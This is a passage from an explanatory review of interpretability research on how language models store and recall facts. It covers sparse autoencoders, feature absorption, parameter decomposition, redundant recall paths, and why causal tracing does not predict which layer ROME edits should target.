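The same problem limits larger networks. With $N$ units and $P$ random patterns, the pattern that the network is recalling pushes each unit towards the right value with a strength of about $N$. The other patterns add random interference with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{NP}$, so the signal exceeds the typical interference by a factor of

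$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{NP}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{P}}$$

With 1,000 units and 50 patterns, the factor is 4.5 and interference flips only a few units in a million. With 138 patterns, the factor falls to 2.7 and about 0.4 per cent of units flip at the first step. Those errors add to the interference on the other units. In 1985, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that a large network can store about 0.138 random patterns per unit. Just below that limit, the network recalls each pattern with fewer than 2 per cent of its units wrong, but above it the network loses all the patterns.

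Distributed memories tolerate damage well but can fail suddenly when overloaded. GPT-J's collapse under repeated ROME edits looks similar, although it may have a different cause. Transformers can use a related kind of associative memory. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that the capacity of these memories grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and that a shallow transformer can combine them to recall facts.

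### Looking up athletes' sports

Trained language models are far harder to analyse. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most detailed attempts, and examines how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The researchers used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and kept only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent.

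They could explain the beginning and the end of the process. The first two layers gather the parts of the name at its last token, mainly through attention. Later attention heads read the sport from that position and carry it to the end of the prompt. One head, in layer 16, matters so much that they could replace everything after it with a linear classifier built from that head's weights and the unembedding. The simplified model still got 98 per cent of the athletes right.

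The lookup happens in between, in five feed-forward layers with about 10,000 neurons each. The layers can't simply add up evidence from the first name and the surname. Suppose a neuron should respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both play basketball, and each part of a name adds a fixed amount to its input. The inputs for the invented names "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" then have the same total as the inputs for the two real names. If both real names push the neuron over its threshold, at least one of the invented names must too.

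Nanda and colleagues first considered whether single neurons might each detect a particular combination of first name and surname and then write all the facts the model stores about that person. If so, the five layers would work independently of one another, but cutting the connections between them clearly reduced performance. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about a person. The team tested this with nine facts about Michael Jordan, replacing each neuron's activation with its average, and found that the neurons that mattered for one fact mostly did not matter for another.

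That second result also counts against the idea that every well-known person has an entity cell, because switching off such a cell should have damaged all nine facts. However, Yona and colleagues found their strongest entity cells in a different model, and Nanda and colleagues tried this on only one athlete.

Two results count against another hypothesis, that the early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code and later layers look up the code. A linear probe became steadily better at reading the sport from layer to layer, but pure scrambling should make the sport unreadable in the early layers. The early layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which pure scrambling wouldn't cause. A weaker version, with some scrambling and some lookup in the same layers, remains possible but is very hard to test.

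One neuron did respond more to baseball players than to other athletes. Removing it raised the model's average error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron probably has other uses, since it also responded to unrelated text such as the word "External" in "External links".

After the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, the team gave up on explaining the lookup. They recommend treating these layers as a closed box that turns a name into a list of attributes, and suspect there may be nothing more to understand. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help predict anyone else's, so there is little structure for training to use, and many tangled arrangements of weights would work equally well.

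This is suggestive evidence for distributed storage, but a failed search can't show that there is nothing to find. The team tried only a few hypotheses, didn't use sparse autoencoders, and studied only a kind of fact that a model has to memorise. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined recall more broadly, with prompts such as one asking for the country of the Colosseum. They found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer. This makes it harder to say where a fact is, because no single mechanism has to supply the whole answer.

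### Several routes to the same fact

A network could also hold a fact more than once. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a subject has to pass through before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts from CounterFact for each.

One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first froze the model's representation of Merkel after a given layer, so that later layers could not change it, and found the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

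Next, they tried skipping layers before that point. They ran the same prompt with Bill Gates as the subject and used the activations from that run to fill the skipped layers. In the Merkel example, sending her initial embedding straight to layer 5 produced "English", but sending it to layer 4 still produced "German", so layer 4 became the first step. From there they again took the longest jump that worked, to layer 8. The resulting path is minimal in that every layer in it seems necessary.

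| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative paths | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer where alternative paths end | 13.9 | 18.1 |

They found the alternative paths by continuing the search past the layer where the first path ended. For about a third of the facts in each model, joining the start of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

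The redundancy is more striking than the skipped layers, for which the evidence is weaker in Llama, where two-thirds of the paths skip none. Hochman and colleagues' definition of a path also includes layers that only convert the subject's representation into a form the next layer can use. Their results show that recall takes several steps, but the fact itself could still enter at just one of them.

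They also say it is unclear whether the model ever uses the alternative paths without intervention. The depth of these paths also depends on the method. When the team filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier representation instead of Gates's activations, the paths ended about three or four layers later. But if the paths can supply a fact when the usual route fails, they matter to anyone who wants to remove that fact, and they could help explain why Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

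### Circles and curves

Some knowledge may be spread out in another sense, in how representations are arranged relative to one another. According to Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), a review of work on the geometry of activations, language models represent the days of the week and the months as circles, and the years of history as a smooth curve.

In an idealised circle, the day with number $k$ has the coordinates

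$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Turning the circle by one-seventh moves each day to the next. One small matrix could therefore provide all seven facts of the form "Tuesday follows Monday", and applying it three times would give the day three days later. The order of the days depends on where the points lie relative to one another, so no single point contains it. The pentagon in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues looks similar, but its five concepts are unrelated, so it doesn't matter which ones are neighbours.

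Methods that assume straight lines work poorly on curved shapes. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is close to the centre of the circle, where there is no day. Goodfire gives an example from a small model trained to predict images of a car in a valley. The model represents the car's position along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along that curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly. When they moved them in a straight line, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place.

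A sparse autoencoder can also split a single shape into many features. Goodfire found a curve in a language model on which words are arranged by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder used 23 features to reconstruct the curve, and none of their labels mentions rhyme. One feature was labelled as words beginning with "Hor", and another as words related to absorption.

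These examples are a problem for the view that each concept is one direction. They are weaker evidence that knowledge is spread over the whole network, because a circle takes up only two dimensions. They also come from subjects with a natural order, such as time, position and sound, whereas a fact like the Eiffel Tower's location has no obvious place on a curve.

### Looking for units in the weights

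All of these studies infer something about weights from measurements of activations, whereas parameter decomposition works on the weights directly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the method as splitting a network's parameters into components that must add up to the original parameters. As few components as possible should be necessary for any given input, and each should be as simple as possible.

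The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and learns several lists, called components, that add up to it. For each batch of inputs, it estimates how much each component contributes to the output and keeps only those with the highest estimates. These must reproduce the full network's behaviour.

The stochastic version (SPD) works with smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

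$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{T}$$

Like a ROME edit, each piece links one input pattern to one output pattern, and both patterns can involve many neurons. For each input $x$, a small additional network estimates how important each piece is, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. SPD then draws a random multiplier $m_c$ between $g_c(x)$ and 1 for each piece and runs the model with

$$W'(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} m_c\, u_c v_c^{T}$$

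If a piece has an importance of 0, SPD may switch it off, leave it on or do anything in between, and the output should stay the same. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. Leaving out some variants, training minimises

$$\Bigl\|W-\sum_{c} u_c v_c^{T}\Bigr\|^2 + \alpha\, D\bigl(\text{output with } W',\ \text{output with } W\bigr) + \beta \sum_{c} |g_c(x)|^{q}$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two sets of predictions, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $q$ are settings. The first term keeps the pieces faithful to the original weights, the second preserves the model's behaviour, and the third favours using few pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that SPD is less sensitive to its settings than APD, works on slightly larger models and better recovers the known mechanisms of toy networks.

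Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to facts in GPT-2 small, using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The decomposition needed 96 pieces for the two together. In the first feed-forward layer, two pieces were active only for Bryant, one at the token "obe" and one at "Bryant", and one piece was active only for Woods.

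When Christensen and Smith removed the directions corresponding to one athlete from the original model, the probability of the right sport fell sharply for that athlete and hardly changed for the other. They had to remove both of Bryant's pieces to reduce the probability for him as far as possible. They also tested the edits on 100 synthetic facts to check that they hadn't merely fitted their two examples. After they suppressed the link from Woods to golf, the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when they asked for the most famous golfer.

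Their evidence doesn't quite support their suggestion that they may have found where the network stores these facts. With only two sentences, a piece can look specific to Bryant because he never had to be distinguished from other basketball players. Another possibility is that the first feed-forward layer identifies the person and later layers supply the sport, as in the account by Nanda and colleagues. If so, removing the piece should also damage facts about Bryant's birthplace or family, whereas removing a stored link to basketball should not.

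*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) introduced a successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and used it on a small language model, including its attention layers. Random multipliers may miss a combination of changes that would show that a supposedly unimportant piece matters, so VPD also tests the pieces against deliberately damaging combinations. According to the paper, this was important for identifying which pieces the output depends on. The pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads, so they didn't follow the model's visible divisions.

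### Separable memories without a location

In the Hopfield network, the two memories share every nonzero connection, yet one can be removed without harming the other. Apart from the diagonal, the network's weight table is the sum of two rank-one matrices, $AA^{T} + BB^{T}$, one for each memory. Subtracting $BB^{T}$ removes pattern B and leaves A stable.

The weights alone don't determine this split, however. The same matrix is also the sum of

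$$\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B)(A+B)^{T} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(A-B)(A-B)^{T}$$

The first piece covers only the units on which the patterns agree, and the second only those on which they differ. Recalling either pattern takes both pieces, whereas with the first split it takes only one. Someone who prefers to use few pieces would therefore choose the split with one piece per memory, but only if they know which patterns the network has to recall.

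Parameter decomposition changes what it means for knowledge to be local. A researcher can subtract a component from the network, even though the component needn't occupy its own neurons or connections. This may be enough for correcting or removing knowledge. Even if Hinton and colleagues are right that a memory has no place among the connections, it could still be possible to change that memory separately from others.

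For language models, the case so far rests on very few facts, and redundancy makes it harder to establish. SPD splits each weight matrix separately, so a fact that a model can retrieve by two routes may depend on different components in different layers. If the second route is inactive when the model answers normally, its components could look unimportant even though they would supply the fact if the first route were removed.

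## Is there one right level of detail for concepts?

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition both favour descriptions with few active pieces. The researcher also has to choose the number of features in a sparse autoencoder before training it. If concepts have natural sizes, sparse autoencoders with different numbers of features should still find much the same concepts. Otherwise, the size of a concept depends partly on the tool, and a count of the concepts in a model would mean little.

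### Why larger dictionaries split features

A larger dictionary often breaks one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three. One responded mainly to the letters, one to the digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

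The training objective partly explains this. If two kinds of landmark have directions 20 degrees apart, one feature halfway between them reconstructs each kind with a squared error of $\sin^2 10° \approx 0.03$, while two features reconstruct both perfectly. Only one feature is active at a time either way, so the sparsity penalty is almost the same. The objective doesn't penalize the size of the dictionary, so an extra feature can reduce the error as long as a group has any variation left.

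The narrower features can still be real, because a model can use both San Francisco and one of its neighbourhoods as concepts. The more serious problem is that adding a narrow feature can change what the broad one responds to.

### How a general feature loses its special cases

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that detect the first letter of a word, a task where the correct answer is always known. A feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S" stayed inactive on some words that start with S, such as "short", which had its own feature. They called this absorption.

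A small calculation shows why it happens. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activations for "snake" contain only $s$, and those for "short" are $s + w$. An SAE could give "short" both features. It could also point the second feature along $s + w$ and use that one alone:

| Word | Separate features: strengths (S, short) | Penalty | Merged feature: strengths (S, short) | Penalty |
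|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| short | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct both words exactly, but the merged one has a lower penalty because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides. An ordinary encoder can produce the merged version, since a detector with the vector $s - w$ gives 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". Training therefore favours a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short".

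This works because "short" never occurs without its first letter, and many concepts are related in this way. Every mention of the Eiffel Tower involves a landmark, so a landmark feature could fail to activate on the Eiffel Tower. The model's activations for "short" still contain $s$, and a linear probe could still read it. The gap is only in the dictionary, and the feature's label doesn't show it. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE was not enough to solve the problem.

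### Larger and smaller dictionaries compared

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of features and concluded that they don't. A canonical set is a unique and complete list of features that don't break down further.

To test whether a smaller SAE's set of features was complete, the researchers inserted features from a larger one. Some could replace similar features in the smaller SAE. Others improved its reconstruction when added, so they must have carried information it lacked. To test whether features break down further, the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. Many of these directions were combinations of broader ones. The direction for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

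Small dictionaries leave things out and large ones contain compounds, and there is no obvious size that avoids both problems. The evidence for compounds is a little weaker than the evidence for omissions, because an SAE trained on directions has the same bias towards reusable parts as any other SAE. The model might still treat Einstein as one item, and only an experiment on the model could show whether it uses the parts separately. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for canonical units by other methods or choosing whatever size of SAE suits the task.

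Even at a fixed size, the features an SAE learns depend on the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only these starting numbers. The runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features. TopK SAEs, which directly limit the number of active features, were less consistent than SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

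Features that recur may be better candidates for natural units. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found that greater stability in SAE units went with greater monosemanticity, meaning how consistently a unit's activation goes with one meaning. The rank correlation was 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE. The paper also matched SAE units in Gemma 2 2B with sememes, the small units of meaning that some linguists use to define words. A single unit rarely corresponded to one sememe, but several units together often recovered one. If the model has a natural level of detail, it probably isn't the level of sememes.

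### SAEs trained on random networks

Stable, readable features could still reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance, and in another they randomised everything except the trained embeddings. They also tested the models as they were before training.

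Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each sparse autoencoder (SAE). A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with a fresh random vector, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

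The control suggests that an SAE can find a feature for "short" in a random network, which has no knowledge of English, because the network still gives the same word a similar representation each time and most words are rare. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the random ones, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

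So the features of trained models do differ from those of random ones, but the usual score doesn't show the difference. Bricken and colleagues saw a clear gap in their one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks when the models were small. This doesn't affect the evidence from interventions, such as the swap from Texas to California, because a random network has no correct answers to change.

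### Curves have no natural number of pieces

Concepts that lie on a curve make the question of size harder still. Suppose an SAE describes points on a circle of radius one, using $n$ evenly spaced directions with one active at a time. A point halfway between two directions is $180/n$ degrees from each, so the closest reconstruction misses it by

$$\sin\left(\frac{180°}{n}\right)$$

The error is 0.5 with six directions, 0.26 with 12 and 0.13 with 24, so each doubling roughly halves it. No number of directions is the right one. The circle is one object with two coordinates, but a larger dictionary can always divide it into smaller arcs.

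*Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds* (Michaud and colleagues, 2025) examines how this could affect large SAEs. In one regime of its mathematical model, an SAE uses so many features on a few curved shapes that it finds far fewer concepts than it has features. It is uncertain whether real SAEs are in this regime. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, May 2026) takes up the broader problem. An SAE divided Goodfire's rhyming curve into 23 features with unrelated labels, so in this case the pieces are clearly smaller than the thing they describe.

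### Keeping several sizes at once

If both broad and narrow concepts are real, a dictionary could contain both on purpose. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after the Russian nesting dolls. The first few features form a small dictionary, which sits inside a larger one, and so on. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations without help from the features outside it:

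$$\sum_{m}\Bigl\|h - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\,d_i\Bigr\|^2 + \text{a limit on active features}$$

The outer sum runs over the chosen sizes $m$. In the example of "short", suppose the small dictionary has the "starts with S" feature and only the large one has the feature for "short". The small dictionary's squared error is 2 if the general feature is inactive, because it misses both $s$ and $w$, but only 1 if the feature is active. Absorption reduces the earlier penalty by only $0.59\lambda$, so it would lower the total loss only if $\lambda$ were above 1.7. In an ordinary SAE, a penalty that strong would shrink a feature of strength 1 to about 0.15.

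Bussmann and colleagues trained these SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and a small model trained on children's stories. The SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones, and their features were better for detecting chosen concepts and for removing one concept without disturbing others. However, they reconstructed the models' activations slightly less accurately.

This is a good answer to the objection that SAEs destroy general concepts, but it doesn't settle whether there is one right level of detail. The researcher still chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and two related concepts at the same level can still merge. The result fits a hierarchy of concepts better than a single list.

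### The same problem with neurons

No researcher chooses how much a neuron covers, but a network's designers choose how many neurons it has, and that may affect how much each one covers. Cammarata's smaller image models had coarser neurons, and thezvi quotes him as expecting the same pattern in language models, with bigger models learning narrower neurons. A neuron's level of detail may therefore be natural to one network but not to the concept itself.

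The share of neurons with one meaning also depends on how we count their activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on each of ten mentions of Colorado and an activation of 1 on each of 1,000 other tokens. Mentions of Colorado make up about 1 per cent of the tokens that activate it. If we weight each token by the square of its activation, they make up half, because the squares sum to 1,000 for both groups. If we ignore activations below 2, they make up all of the tokens that remain.

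Something like this explains the jump in the figures for GPT-2 XL from 1.7 to about 70 per cent. The earlier figure matches a count in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. The later figure counts any neuron with one main meaning. A neuron can easily have one main meaning even if a short explanation captures less than half of its variance, and thezvi warns against treating Cammarata's figures as directly comparable with the older one.

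Tigges and colleagues found that weak activations hardly matter, which is a reason to prefer the looser count. Deciding what counts as one thing is harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a neuron for "blue", which should be strongly active on that word, stay near zero otherwise and push the output towards blue things when a researcher activates it. Cammarata is more permissive and would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as "one neuron with a few grouped meanings", on the grounds that the network handles them as similar.

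He may be right, but the claim is hard to refute if descriptions can be any length. Cammarata describes one neuron as tracking the righteous feeling of a buyer whose bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. That description is oddly specific, but it could be exactly right. We can test it by using it to predict how the neuron responds to new cases, including ones where it should stay inactive.

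### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda raised several objections in October 2026, soon after Cammarata's essay appeared. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought its standard was too loose and several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

The later studies partly address the complaint about definitions. Tigges and colleagues' modes and the output vectors that Shone and Dunlap interpreted depend less on whether a person sees a resemblance among the inputs that activate a neuron. But neither approach shows that a neuron matches a human concept, and the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested still missed part of what the neurons do.

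Nanda also worries about completeness, arguing in Hindustan Times that it may be possible to understand part of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Better descriptions of single neurons don't solve this, because the meaning depends on which neurons are active together. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more combinations of three or more.

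Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, because each new explanation of a neuron has to fit with those of its neighbours. He thinks that mapping a whole network may be easier than picking out a vague concept such as "deception" from it. The circuits that Arora and colleagues built from about 200 neurons give this some support, since most combinations of neurons evidently don't matter for a given task. But the objection still stands, because those tasks were narrow and the researchers knew in advance which behaviour they wanted to explain.

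### What would settle the matter

A convincing set of units would have to recur across different methods, predict the effect of removing a unit, and help with a practical task. SAE features have a mixed record on all three.

Agreement between methods is easiest to check in a network whose units are already clear. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a network built to have neurons with specific meanings, and compares them with the directions that SAEs and transcoders find. In one setting, with eight features active at a time, the match was as follows, with 1 for identical directions:

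| Method | Match with neurons' input vectors | Match with neurons' output vectors | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.036 |
| Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.009 |

The SAE's reconstruction error was under 4 per cent on a normalised scale, but most of its directions were far from the network's own, so a low error is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right units. The transcoder's directions were closer, probably because it learns the layer's inputs and outputs together.

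The evidence for predicting the effect of removal is currently more detailed for neurons, thanks to tests by Tigges and colleagues. SAE features can also change a model's output in the way their labels suggest, but absorption makes it risky to use a label to predict what will happen in an untested case.

SAEs have been disappointing in practical tests. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways to detect and steer concepts in two Gemma 2 models, and SAEs weren't competitive at either task. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, a better method was to take the average activations for texts that contain a concept, subtract the average for texts that don't, and use the resulting direction. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Callum McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary linear probes detected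 harmful requests better than probes on SAE features, especially when the requests were unlike the training examples. They also announced that they would give SAE research a lower priority.

Other results are more favourable to SAEs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, found that many features respond to a concept but have little effect on the output. Choosing features by their effect made steering two to three times better and brought it close to methods trained on labelled examples. The title of a later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, is a reply to *AxBench*. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a light-hearted note by an adviser to two of the *AxBench* researchers, points this out. Goodfire has also put SAE probes into production with the Japanese company Rakuten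 to detect personal information.

The poor results are stronger evidence against SAE dictionaries than against the idea that concepts are directions, because the simpler methods that beat SAEs also use directions. A linear probe for harmful requests, for example, is a single direction in the activations. The probe gets its level of detail from examples that a person has labelled as harmful or not, while an SAE has to find a level without labels. The same model can have a direction for "landmark", one for "landmark in Paris" and one for the Eiffel Tower, and no test has yet singled out one of these as the level of detail at which the model stores concepts.

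## Does finding where a fact is recalled show where to change it?

Changing a memory requires knowing where in the network to intervene. Causal tracing seems to show where, because it finds the layers on which recall of a fact depends. Editors such as ROME then change weights in that region. This assumes that a layer stores a fact if recall depends on that layer. If that were true, an edit at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there.

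### Tracing scores and edit success

Hase and colleagues tested this prediction in their study of GPT-J. For each fact and layer, they calculated how much of the probability lost to noise came back when they restored the feed-forward outputs around that layer:

$$T = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

They then used ROME at the same layer to insert a false answer, and scored the edit by how much of the possible gain it achieved:

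$$S = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

If the new answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, the score is 0.75.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13, so edits there worked very slightly worse on the facts that tracing linked most strongly to that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit.

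They also tried to predict edit success across all nine layers they had edited:

| Information used for the prediction | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME almost always worked. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variation in scores probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which leaves very little for tracing results to explain. A fairer test would use edits that fail more often.

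### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Inserting a false answer also differs from tracing, which starts from a noisy subject and tests for the right answer. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four more tasks, using the example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" likely |
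| Tracing reversal | Normal | Bring back the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" likely |

They ran the tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. On average, the choice of layer now explained 58.5 per cent of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

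Tracing helped most clearly in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about 3 points, compared with 1.5 elsewhere. Only this task adds noise to the subject, and Hase and colleagues think that is why tracing helped. Even here, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. The task also has little practical use, since users don't need a model to answer correctly about a garbled name.

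The result for erasure is the most surprising, because if tracing had found the weights that store a fact, changing those weights should have been a good way to remove it. The experiments covered only short English prompts and models of up to six billion parameters, but the result also held for a second dataset and when the team located facts by setting activations to zero.

### A good layer for most facts

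The choice of layer clearly matters, but tracing where a fact is recalled reveals little about which layer to edit. One explanation is that the best layer is much the same for every fact. To test this, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) edited each fact at every layer, using three models and five datasets. It then compared the best layer for each fact with the layer that worked best on average.

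The single layer was usually nearly as good, with a success rate above 0.95 in most cases. It did worst on a dataset called WikiBio, but still clearly beat the layer chosen by tracing:

| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

The first column slightly overstates the benefit of layer-by-layer choice, because the best of many results is always partly due to luck. The best single layer differed between models, and Datta and colleagues could usually find a good one using a different set of facts. This suggests that an edit's success depends more on how the model's later layers use what the edit adds than on where the model stores each fact.

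Tracing can still predict, on average, which layers are best to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. They edited four adjacent layers at a time, at different positions in the network, and compared the success rates with the tracing effects. The rank correlation was 0.98 for the model LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream.

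Tracing seems to have worked in Dream. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one on silencing feed-forward layers, gave closely matching results in both models, with correlations of at least 0.90. Unlike edits to the other model, edits to Dream kept working well in later layers, where the tracing effect had already fallen. When edits work in most windows, the windows' ranking depends on small differences, so the low correlation between tracing and editing success may matter little in practice.

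The LLaDA result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding. Park and Jo averaged over many facts and compared layers, while Hase and colleagues tested whether differences in tracing results between facts predicted differences in edit success. Tracing may therefore find a good region for facts in general without finding the best layer for a particular fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location.

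Tracing the same fact can also point to different layers when the prompt is reworded. Benz and colleagues found that three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower fact led to three different layers, and that rewording the Space Needle prompt moved the traced layer from 18 to 14. The weights were the same each time, so the wording changed which layer recall depended on most. For Elon Musk's birthplace, tracing pointed to layer 7, but an edit there had much the same effect as their edit at layer 17.

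### Knowledge neurons for grammar

The search for knowledge neurons relies on a similar inference on a smaller scale, that if a few neurons strongly affect an answer, they store the fact. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" in place of "those" would be wrong whatever one knows about Carl or horses.

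The method found neurons for grammar in BERT, as it had for facts. The same neuron appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Another appeared for 93 per cent of the pairs with "this" and 75 per cent of the pairs with "that". The neurons for grammar and for facts were about equally concentrated, and both were in the top layers. The method therefore finds neurons that matter for a prediction, whether or not the prediction involves a fact.

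Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, although the search for it had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those". It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually appears with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", which reflect how often words occur together and don't count as knowledge. But the neuron could instead represent the idea of several things, which would explain the effect on "scattered" equally well. It would then represent a concept, though still not a fact.

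Silencing the neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which edits through knowledge neurons succeeded 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME by changing GPT-2 XL's answer about whom to see for a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer. The edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". When they changed "are" to "is" after "the authors", the verb after "the pilots" stayed the same. They take these results as evidence that ROME changes associations between particular words. This is a fair criticism of the edits, but it is weaker evidence about how the model stored the original knowledge. Before the edit, the model recommended a dentist for "toothache", "tooth pain" and "odontalgia", so its original knowledge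 was broader than the change ROME made.

### Neurons that affect many answers

A neuron unrelated to a fact could also affect its recall. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, looked for such neurons among the 3,072 in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small. He had already identified 27 that seemed to control how the layer adjusts predictions. Some of them push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in".

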